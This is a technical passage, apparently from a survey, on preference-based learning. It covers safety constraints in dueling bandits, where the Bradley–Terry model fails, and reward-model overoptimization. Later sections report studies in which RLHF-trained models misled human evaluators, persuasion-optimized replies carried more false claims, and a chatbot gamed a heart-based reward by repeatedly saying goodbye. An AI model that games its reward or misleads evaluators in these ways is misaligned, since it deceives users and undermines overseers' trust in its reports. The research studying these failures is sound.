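This score depends only on a difference in utility, so adding a constant to every utility leaves it unchanged. The best option scores ½, because it would tie with itself, and every other option scores between 0 and ½. If the learner shows xᵢ and yᵢ in round i, and the baseline would have chosen bᵢ, the constraint is

Σ max{ s(xᵢ), s(yᵢ) } ≥ (1 − α) Σ s(bᵢ)

for the sums over the first t rounds, at every t. As with conservative bandits for ratings, α is the fraction the developer is willing to lose. Suppose the baseline is always one unit of utility below the best option, so that it scores 0.27. With α = 0.1, the better of the two options shown must score at least 0.24 on average, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.14 units.

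Deb and colleagues construct an example in which CLUCB's safety test, the obvious way to enforce this, fails. The test adds up lower bounds on the rewards of the options tried. In the example, each option has a utility of ½ + gu, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that the learner can see, and g = (1 − α)/4. Two options arrive in each round, and the baseline always picks the worse one, so no choice could break the constraint.

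The ½ cancels in every comparison, so the learner cannot estimate it. Its confidence set always includes the case where the ½ is replaced by zero and no option is worth more than g. With α = 0.1, g is 0.225, but the test requires at least 0.45 per round. The learner must therefore use the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs, and with high probability its regret grows linearly with time.

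This happens even though the learner knows the baseline's exact utility in every round. Deb and colleagues point out that a different test would work, one that measures each new option's difference from the baseline and then adds the baseline's known utility. The ½ cancels in the difference, so uncertainty about it no longer matters. The example therefore rules out copying CLUCB's test unchanged, but it doesn't rule out guarantees on utility when the baseline's utility is known.

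### How MaxInP-BC decides what to show

Developers seldom know the baseline's utility, so Deb and colleagues' main algorithm, MaxInP-BC, works with scores. It assumes that utility is a linear function of d features of each option. In each round it keeps the promising options, meaning those that no other option is known to beat. With high probability the best option is among them. The candidate pair is the two promising options whose difference in utility is most uncertain. Write w for the standard deviation of that difference and D for the largest possible difference between any two options. Every promising option is then within

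c = min( D, 2βw )

of the best one. The logistic curve's slope is never more than ¼, so the better option in the candidate pair scores at least ½ − c/4. The ½ in this formula is the score of the best option, which the learner knows by definition, without having to estimate any option's utility.

The algorithm keeps a safety budget that starts at zero. Showing the candidate pair would change the budget by

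½ − c/4 − (1 − α) s(b)

and the algorithm shows the pair only if the budget would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it shows the baseline with a partner, which adds α s(b).

Suppose α = 0.1, the baseline scores 0.4 and c is 2. The candidate pair would change the budget by 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.36 = −0.36, and each round with the baseline adds 0.04. If c stayed at 2, nine baseline rounds would offset one candidate pair. Once c falls to 0.5, the candidate pair adds 0.015 to the budget, so the algorithm no longer needs the baseline.

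To learn faster, MaxInP-BC pairs the baseline with the promising option whose difference from it is most uncertain. Comparing the baseline with itself would teach the learner nothing, because the answer would be random. By the triangle inequality, the chosen option's difference from the baseline is at least half as uncertain as the difference between the two options in the candidate pair, so the learner keeps gaining information while being cautious.

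### What the guarantee costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is of order

d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²s₀²)

up to logarithms. Here Δ is the furthest the baseline can fall below the best option and s₀ = p(−Δ) is the lowest score it can then have. (The paper's abstract gives the first term as d√(T/κ), but the theorem and its proof give d√T/κ, which is about 7.5 times larger when κ = 0.018.) Regret here is the gap in utility between the best option and the average of the two shown. The learner doesn't need the baseline's exact score, only an upper limit on Δ, for which D will do.

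The second term is the loss due to caution. Deb and colleagues emphasize that it doesn't grow with T and is therefore negligible in the long run, but T may never get large enough for that. With ten features, utilities that span 4 units, a baseline one unit below the best and α = 0.05, the limit on the number of baseline rounds is about 1.8 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The actual number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

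A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles nonlinear utilities. It can use any online regression method with a known limit on its prediction errors, and it assumes that the true utility function is in the class the method searches. Its safety test can't simply use the predicted scores, because a model can correctly predict every comparison it has seen and still be wrong about safety. In one of Deb and colleagues' examples, two models both predict that a pair of options will split the votes evenly, but both options score 0.25 under the first model and 0.40 under the second, and the constraint requires 0.30. Repeating that comparison would never reveal which model is right, so the algorithm would need to compare one of the options with the baseline, which it would beat a third of the time under the first model and half the time under the second.

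BTIGW-BC therefore tests safety using a limit on its total regret and continues to learn from the comparisons that include the baseline.

Deb and colleagues ran both algorithms for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems each, alongside versions without the safety constraint. The safety ratio in the table is the total score of the better options shown, divided by the baseline's total. The constraint requires this ratio to be at least 1 − α.

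| Utilities | Method | Lowest average safety ratio | Required ratio | Regret relative to the unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Linear | MaxInP-BC | 0.991 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Linear | Baseline only | 1 | 0.95 | about 4.9 |
| General | Unconstrained | 0.862 | 0.98 | 1 |
| General | BTIGW-BC | 1.014 | 0.98 | 2.69 |
| General | Baseline only | 1 | 0.98 | about 6.6 |

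The two unconstrained versions were below the required ratio for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds, respectively. With a looser constraint or fewer options, BTIGW-BC did at least as well as its unconstrained counterpart.

The safe versions used much narrower confidence bounds than the theorem requires. For MaxInP-BC, the researchers multiplied β by 0.05, a value they chose by testing on other simulated problems. They acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies at these settings. The safety ratios are also averages over the 50 problems, so they don't rule out violations on individual ones.

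### What the constraint permits

The constraint counts only the better of the two options, so the other can be arbitrarily bad. A learner that always showed the baseline next to a reply from x = 1 would always satisfy it. MaxInP-BC wouldn't do this indefinitely, because it picks partners from the promising options and its regret bound counts both options, but it could at the start, when every option is promising.

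The risk of showing users a second option depends on what they do with it. They can ignore the worse of two restaurant suggestions, but if they read two replies about whether to stop taking a medication and one is dangerous, they may prefer that one.

Both options can also be bad in the same round. No score is below zero, so a terrible pair reduces the margin above the constraint by at most (1 − α) s(b), while each baseline round adds α s(b). With α = 0.1, nine baseline rounds add enough margin to allow one round in which both replies are terrible. MaxInP-BC requires more baseline rounds when c is large, but the constraint itself does not. Deb and colleagues mention a stricter version, which would require every pair to meet the standard, as a question for future work.

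Even that version would only compare options with each other. If the current assistant has an approval of 2.5, a learner can match that approval in every round without ever showing anyone a reply from a setting above 3.

### Asking a second question

To enforce a fixed threshold, the developer has to ask people for more than preferences. StageOpt's separate stages make this easy. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues point out that the second stage can use any dueling-bandit method in place of GP-UCB. The safety readings remain numerical, while the patient only says which of two stimulation patterns works better. In the version they tested, each new option is compared with the one from the previous trial.

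Every option the patient experiences has to be in the safe set, so both options in a comparison meet the threshold. This requirement is much stronger than Deb and colleagues' constraint. The safety theorem still applies, because it concerns only the numerical readings. But the proof that StageOpt finds a nearly optimal option also assumes numerical readings of the objective.

For the assistant, users could choose between two replies while experts score the advice, but the experts' scores would have to satisfy the assumptions from the previous section.

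Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, ask people for less. After watching a four-legged robot walk between obstacles with several different controller settings, a person says which run was better and labels each run "safe" or "unsafe". The chance of a "safe" label is

P(safe) = p( (f(x) − h) / c₀ )

where c₀ measures how noisy the labels are. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of the second option. A label is in effect a comparison with an imaginary option that is only just acceptable, and that is why it can locate the threshold when ordinary comparisons can't. The researchers fix h at zero, and the labels then show which settings have utilities above zero.

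Their algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, tries a setting only if

μ(x) + λ₀ σ(x) > h

with λ₀ = −0.5 in the experiments. The estimate therefore has to be half a standard deviation above the threshold. If the surrogate is right, a setting that only just passes has about a 31% chance of being unsafe, compared with about 2% for a bound with β = 2. The first few settings are random picks from the whole range, with no safe starting set.

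Cosner and colleagues accept this because they consider unsafe runs undesirable but not catastrophic. The robot's controller has its own protection against collisions, and the learning only adjusts how cautious the controller is. In 50 simulated runs, the safety rule reduced the number of unsafe trials with little effect on accuracy. The researchers then tried 90 settings in a simulation of the robot, 21 in the laboratory and 9 outdoors. With settings derived from worst-case theory, the robot was safe but made no progress towards its goal. With the learned settings, it got between the obstacles with minor safety violations.

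The method also assumes that one utility function explains both the preferences and the labels, so an unsafe option is always worse than a safe one. This is reasonable for a robot that might hit something. But users of an AI assistant may prefer a flattering reply that experts would call unsafe, so the developer would need a separate function for safety.

### When choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

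Developers can test the Bradley–Terry model by checking whether log-odds add up as it predicts. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. In general, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if this holds for every cycle, some set of utilities reproduces all the observed frequencies.

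Disagreement between people can break the condition even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reply is best, so Deb and colleagues' score has no meaning here. They suggest defining it against a von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. In this example, the mixture gives each reply a third of the time.

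When users disagree, comparisons between two options can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 70% of users value reply A one unit more than reply B, while the other 30% value it four units less. On average, A is worth half a unit less than B. But A wins 73% of the comparisons in the first group and 2% in the second, or about 52% overall. A learner that fits one utility function to everyone's answers will therefore rank A slightly above B. Ratings would show that A has the lower average because they record how strongly the minority objects.

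### Inattentive raters

People may also overlook the thing that matters. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as

η + a (f(A) − f(B))

where f is the value the rater would assign after considering all the relevant information, a is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a bias towards one option, for example because it is longer or comes first. Suppose one reply is two units better than another, but only because of a subtle factual error in the worse one. If a = 0.1 and there is no bias, the better reply wins just 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats this as a difference of 0.2, although the true difference is ten times as large.

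If attention varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the flaw in C is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, because B's wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

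Collecting more answers of the same kind won't fix this. Xing proves that any set of true values is compatible with the observed frequencies if the biases can be anything. Even with no bias and a known level of attention, a, the number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows as 1/a², and no number is enough if a is zero. To tell a one-unit advantage from a one-unit disadvantage with at most a 5% chance of error, a learner needs at least 324 comparisons when a = 0.1 and at least 4 when a = 1.

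Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, weighted by how often each pair appeared, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may take more attention.

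The Bradley–Terry model is slightly wrong for these votes. Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, using it loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The votes also pool many users and many questions, which can produce cycles even when every user pays attention.

Passing this test would provide only limited reassurance. If every rater gives familiar formatting the same bonus in every comparison, the log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle and the model fits perfectly, but the fitted utilities include the bonus. The same would be true of a constant bonus for flattery, so the test can't detect the gap between what people choose and what they would endorse on reflection.

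### Regret and safety under a wrong choice model

The proofs in Kayal et al. and Deb et al. assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Neither includes a term for the model's error, like the Tε term that Bogunovic and Krause derived for ratings. Xing studies what can be learned from comparisons and does not give a regret bound.

Xing's three-reply example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of trials. Suppose MR-LPF chose among those replies using a kernel that treats them as unrelated. It would compare the three pairs about equally often, fit a higher utility to B than to A, and discard A once its confidence bounds were narrow enough. From then on it would show only B or C. Since A beats B 60% of the time, the regret would be at least 0.1 per trial, or about 1,000 over 10,000 trials. Measured by the replies' true values, the loss would be at least one unit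 per trial.

With few options, the developer can avoid this by separately estimating how often one option beats the other in each pair, without assuming any utilities. But a dial with 101 positions has 5,050 pairs to estimate. The separate estimates would show that A beats B, but they wouldn't correct for inattention, because how often an option wins depends on what raters notice.

MaxInP-BC relies on the fitted utilities when it shows a candidate pair, so if the choice model is wrong, both options may be worse than the algorithm has calculated. When it shows the baseline with another option, the better of the two is at least as good as the baseline, whatever the choice model. The algorithm shows candidate pairs more often as it becomes more confident, so an error in the model matters more later in the run.

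Safety labels have a similar weakness if attention affects them as it affects comparisons. Suppose a rater who notices nothing wrong labels a reply "safe" 88% of the time, so the bias is η = 2. Suppose also that a drug interaction puts a reply two units below the threshold, but few raters would spot it, so attention is low (a = 0.1). The log-odds of a "safe" label are then 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and 86% of raters would label the dangerous reply safe.

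## What happens when the learned model itself becomes the target?

The learners described so far show a person every option they try. Language models can produce far too many replies for that, so under arrangement (c), developers search for replies that a frozen reward model, f̂, scores highly. Scoring a reply takes only computing time, so the optimizer can examine thousands of replies for every one that a person has judged. At first, people would also like the higher-scoring replies better, but past some point the search leads to overoptimization.

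### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is to have the assistant write n replies to each prompt and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. The language model doesn't change. A larger n means stronger optimization, and the KL divergence from the starting policy measures how strong it is.

Let u be the share of the assistant's possible replies that score lower than a given reply. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the density of u is n uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the replies that users see. For those replies log u averages −1/n, so

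KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for n = 2, 2.5 nats for n = 32 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

The formula assumes that no two replies have the same score. If an assistant always gives the same reply, the divergence is zero for every n, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off as n grows.

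Best-of-n can make any particular reply at most n times as likely as before. If the assistant would give some bizarre reply one time in a million, best-of-100 gives it at most one time in ten thousand, however highly the reward model scores it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, has no such cap. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The adjusted model then replies to the next batch. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the model, but thousands of small updates can still add up to a large change.

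With a KL penalty of weight τ, the ideal result has an exact formula, which Liu and colleagues give as

π(y) = π₀(y) exp( f̂(y)/τ ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher. With τ = 0.5, the better-scoring reply ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. With τ = 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. True approval appears nowhere in the formula, so if the extra point is an error in f̂, the policy moves towards the error just as quickly.

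### A reward model in place of people

Finding out when true approval starts to fall requires measuring it at many levels of optimization, which takes a very large number of human judgments. To avoid collecting that many, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies from a language model in the GPT-3 family, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during optimization. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and the standard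 deviation of gold scores to one, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

In the best-of-n formula, *a* sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The two methods have different values of *a* and *b*.

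Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and chose these because they fitted well, but did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the results well when they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

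### An example with invented coefficients

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain is then d − 0.2d², which reaches its maximum of a²/(4b) = 1.25 at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. It returns to zero at d = a/b = 5, or 25 nats.

The last column of the table shows what a developer would expect from a proxy whose score rises in proportion to d. The proportional rise is a simplification, since Gao and colleagues found the proxy scores harder to fit than the gold scores.

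| Replies per prompt, n | KL divergence (nats) | True gain | Gain the proxy predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 3.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 | 5.00 |

Best-of-16 achieves 79% of the highest possible gain, and going from 100 replies to 1,400, where the true gain peaks, adds only 0.07. At n = 60,000 the true gain is still only 7% below its peak, although the proxy's estimate is nearly three times the true figure. With these coefficients, the true gain would fall to zero only at about 200 billion replies per prompt, which is more than anyone could draw.

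A developer who uses reinforcement learning could get there, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. According to their formulas, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

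The two methods peak at different KL divergences, so a peak position measured in nats for one doesn't apply to the other. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to pass it. Some of that divergence probably comes from changes in wording that affect neither score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

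### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. They tried several penalty sizes and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of gold score against distance, so it worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

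As the proxy's size increased, b fell smoothly for both methods, so the gain peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its replies were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

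All of these models are from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### How much a larger data set buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing relationship with data. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain grows like

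√min(log M, K)

The scarcer of the two resources sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use what was learned from the comparisons, and if M is small, there is too little comparison data to justify moving further.

In their theory, the true values of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all replies are relevant to any given prompt. The proof that the gain can't be larger has two short parts.

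A policy that uses no information about quality has an average gain of zero. A policy within a KL divergence of K from it can gain at most K/t + ts²/2, for any t > 0. The smallest of these bounds is s√(2K).

(ii) M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. The policy has no information about any other reply, so it can expect only an average value from one. Its gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of the best relevant reply among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared replies are relevant, and the largest of N normal draws is about s√(2 log N) above the mean. This limits the gain to s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

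Suppose M = 300,000 and every reply is relevant to every prompt, so p = 1. The data then allow a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations. With K = 2, the divergence limits the gain to 2 standard deviations, and collecting more comparisons can't raise that limit. If only one reply in a thousand is relevant, the limit from the data falls to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is achievable by picking about √(2M) replies and comparing every pair to rank them. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant reply, or the best of a smaller random group if K is tight. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The gain has the same form when the answers are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the guaranteed amount is smaller.

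Ten times more data raises this ceiling very little. If log M is the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 30,000 raises the ceiling by 13%, going to 300,000 raises it by another 11%, and going to 3 million by another 9%. At one minute per comparison, the last step would take 45,000 hours. To double the ceiling, the developer would have to raise M to the fourth power, from 3,000 to 81 trillion. Ten times more data also adds at most 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget.

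The theorem gives an upper bound but doesn't explain why true approval falls beyond the peak. The proof uses a proxy equal to the average true value of each reply given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, the predicted gain is right on average, so the gains from further optimization can level off but it never does harm. The reward models that developers train don't have this property, for reasons discussed in the next section.

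### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of training data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, generated 600 replies to each, and used the gold model to label 300 pairs per prompt. For each proxy size and type of label, they compared ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

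A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain for the smallest proxies, 98.9% for the middle size and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exact formula for KL-penalized optimization, applied to the sampled replies. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the gold model's labels, the fit of the first curve fell to around 95% for the two smaller sizes.

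The experiment can't clearly distinguish √(log M) from plain log M. For the smallest proxies, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and did very slightly better with noisy ones. Tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. The choice hardly matters for a developer planning the next data set. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add as much as the previous tenfold increase under plain log M, and about 9% less under √(log M).

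A larger concern is that the data sets grew only by adding prompts. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

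### Errors that a gold model leaves out

In both experiments the gold model is right by definition. If it overrates long or flattering replies and the proxy learns to do the same, the policy will produce more of them and its gold score will rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between people's labels and what they want. Adding random noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce this mismatch, because shared mistakes don't average out the way random errors do.

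*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often human evaluators approved a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On question answering, approval rose by 9.4 points with one reward model and 6.0 points with another, and on programming tasks it rose by 14.3 points. The answers were barely more correct than before, and evaluators more often accepted wrong ones as right. A gold model that predicted these evaluators' judgments perfectly would therefore have scored the model higher after training.

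*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's political opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, an AI model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a modest amount of best-of-n optimization, about 1.6 nats per reply. With open Llama models, it moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the source of the added persuasion, since telling a model to make up information lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. The gain was much smaller for commercial models, possibly because their replies to a given message varied less, so there was less to choose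 from.

The largest test with real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none directly optimized for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, each with a different weight on this score, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

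| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in actual hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still talking, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts from real users was still rising at that weight, so developers who looked only at the reaction they were optimizing would have seen no overoptimization. The helpfulness figures are less certain, because they come from a reward model trained on experts' preferences and not from the users themselves.

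OpenAI was in a similar position with its GPT-4o update, because it had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

None of these studies increases the optimization step by step and asks people to rate the results at each step, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, come closest. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and used either one person's ratings or an AI model's scores as the proxy. They then gave more weight to the texts with higher proxy scores and calculated how much the average rating from the other people rose. For small divergences, they prove that the gain is approximately

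A√KL + B·KL

which has the same form as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with B in place of −b. The coefficient A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. With a perfect correlation, the first term would equal s√(2K), the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derive. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would start out half as steep.

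Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. Including the B term reduced the average error by 6% to 34%, depending on the data set, though the smallest reduction could be due to chance. The ratings therefore support a curve that isn't quite a straight line in √KL, even at the start. In a separate test with a trained language model, the gain was only about half of what reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence, but that test used a different reward model for scoring.

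The researchers checked their predictions with human ratings mainly up to a divergence of 0.10 nats. Even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19 nats, and the peak in the invented example was at 6.25 nats, more than sixty times the divergence up to which they mainly checked.

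## Is overoptimization the same failure as a wrong surrogate?

A wrong surrogate and an overoptimized reward model both do damage when the optimizer picks an option because the model overrates it. For surrogates, the loss from a wrong model was at most proportional to ε, the largest error, up to a magnification factor. If that result carried over to reward models, developers could optimize them as hard as they liked.

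### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every option x. The developer can then make the proxy safe by raising the threshold from h to h + ε. If f̂(x) ≥ h + ε, then

f(x) ≥ f̂(x) − ε ≥ h

so every option that passes the test is safe. Let x̂ be the option with the highest proxy score among those that pass, and let x be any other option that passes. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − ε ≥ f̂(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε

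The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest score. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. With ε = 0.2 and h = 3, the developer would require a score of 3.2 and lose at most 0.4 points. The proof doesn't depend on the number of options searched, so picking the best of 200 billion replies would be as safe as picking the best of two.

If one proxy is both the objective and the constraint, the guarantee holds relative to all options, because the highest-scoring option passes the test whenever any option does. If approval and safety have separate models, the guarantee holds only relative to options that pass the tightened test, which may exclude a very good option whose safety is just above h.

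### When the error is small on average

Reward-model training doesn't control the largest error. As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers choose the f̂ that maximizes

(1/M) Σ log P̂(preferred reply beats rejected reply)

over M comparisons, where P̂ is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from f̂. Because this is an average, a huge error on a rare kind of reply hardly affects it. Maran and Szepesvári point out that average accuracy is often enough for making predictions, but a learner that has to find the best option needs accuracy at each point.

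Suppose an assistant has 10,000 equally likely replies to a prompt. The true approval of 9,990 of them ranges evenly from 3 to 5, and f̂ predicts it exactly. The other ten have a true approval of 1, but f̂ scores each of them 6. The mean error is 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005 points. Best-of-n picks a bad reply whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Replies per prompt, n | Chance of a bad reply | Average proxy score | Average true approval |
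|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.08 | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.63 | 2.47 |

True approval rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, as in the experiments with gold reward models. At n = 1,000, average true approval is below the threshold of 3. A developer who checked f̂ on 100 random replies would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. Capping the scores at 5 wouldn't help either, because the bad replies would still be at the top.

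A bad reply that the proxy overrates affects best-of-n only if it gets the highest score in the sample, but reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad reply can slow training even if the proxy scores it below the best reply. If the proxy scores it above the starting policy's average, the policy may stall near it.

An average error of e allows an error as large as e/p on a reply that has probability p. In the example, the entire error could fall on one reply, which f̂ would then overrate by 50 points.

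If f̂ − f were smooth, a small average error would rule out a large error at one end of the agreeableness dial. Suppose the training data cover the dial evenly, and f̂ − f can change by at most 12 points per unit. An error of size E at one end must then taper off over a distance of at least E/12, which adds at least E²/24 to the average. An average error of 0.005 therefore limits E to about 0.35. The assumptions behind a Gaussian process protect the optimizer in this way when they are true. The optimizer has no such protection with text, because adding "don't" to a piece of medical advice can change its approval by several points.

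Without smoothness, the developer would have to check every reply separately. Estimating all 10,000 to within half a point with 95% confidence takes about 413 ratings per reply by Hoeffding's inequality, or 4.1 million in total.

### Why low training error doesn't guarantee low regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their ICML paper, call this problem "error-regret mismatch". They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They call a training distribution safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most e, any policy that is optimal for that model has regret below a limit ℓ.

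Their first theorem is encouraging. If the training distribution gives every option a positive probability, it is safe for some small enough e. For a single choice among replies, their sufficient condition becomes

e < p_min ℓ / √2

where p_min is the probability of the rarest reply. With 10,000 equally likely replies and ℓ = 0.25, the average error would have to be below about 0.00007 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 70 times smaller than in the example. A language model has vastly more replies, and most are far rarer.

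The other theorems fix e in advance. A distribution is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least ℓ and uses only replies that make up less than a fraction e of the training data. A reward model could be right about everything else and still give those replies the top score. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers would be very rare in training, so overrating them would barely raise the training error.

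Changing the training data may not help. If at least 1/e bad policies give entirely different replies from one another, no training distribution is safe, because the replies of at least one policy must have a total probability of e or less. With e = 1%, a hundred such policies would be enough.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The theorem for RLHF assumes that the starting policy gives every reply a positive probability, and that every prompt has a reply with low true reward that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Under these conditions, comparisons of replies drawn from the starting policy are unsafe training data, whichever prompts the developer chooses.

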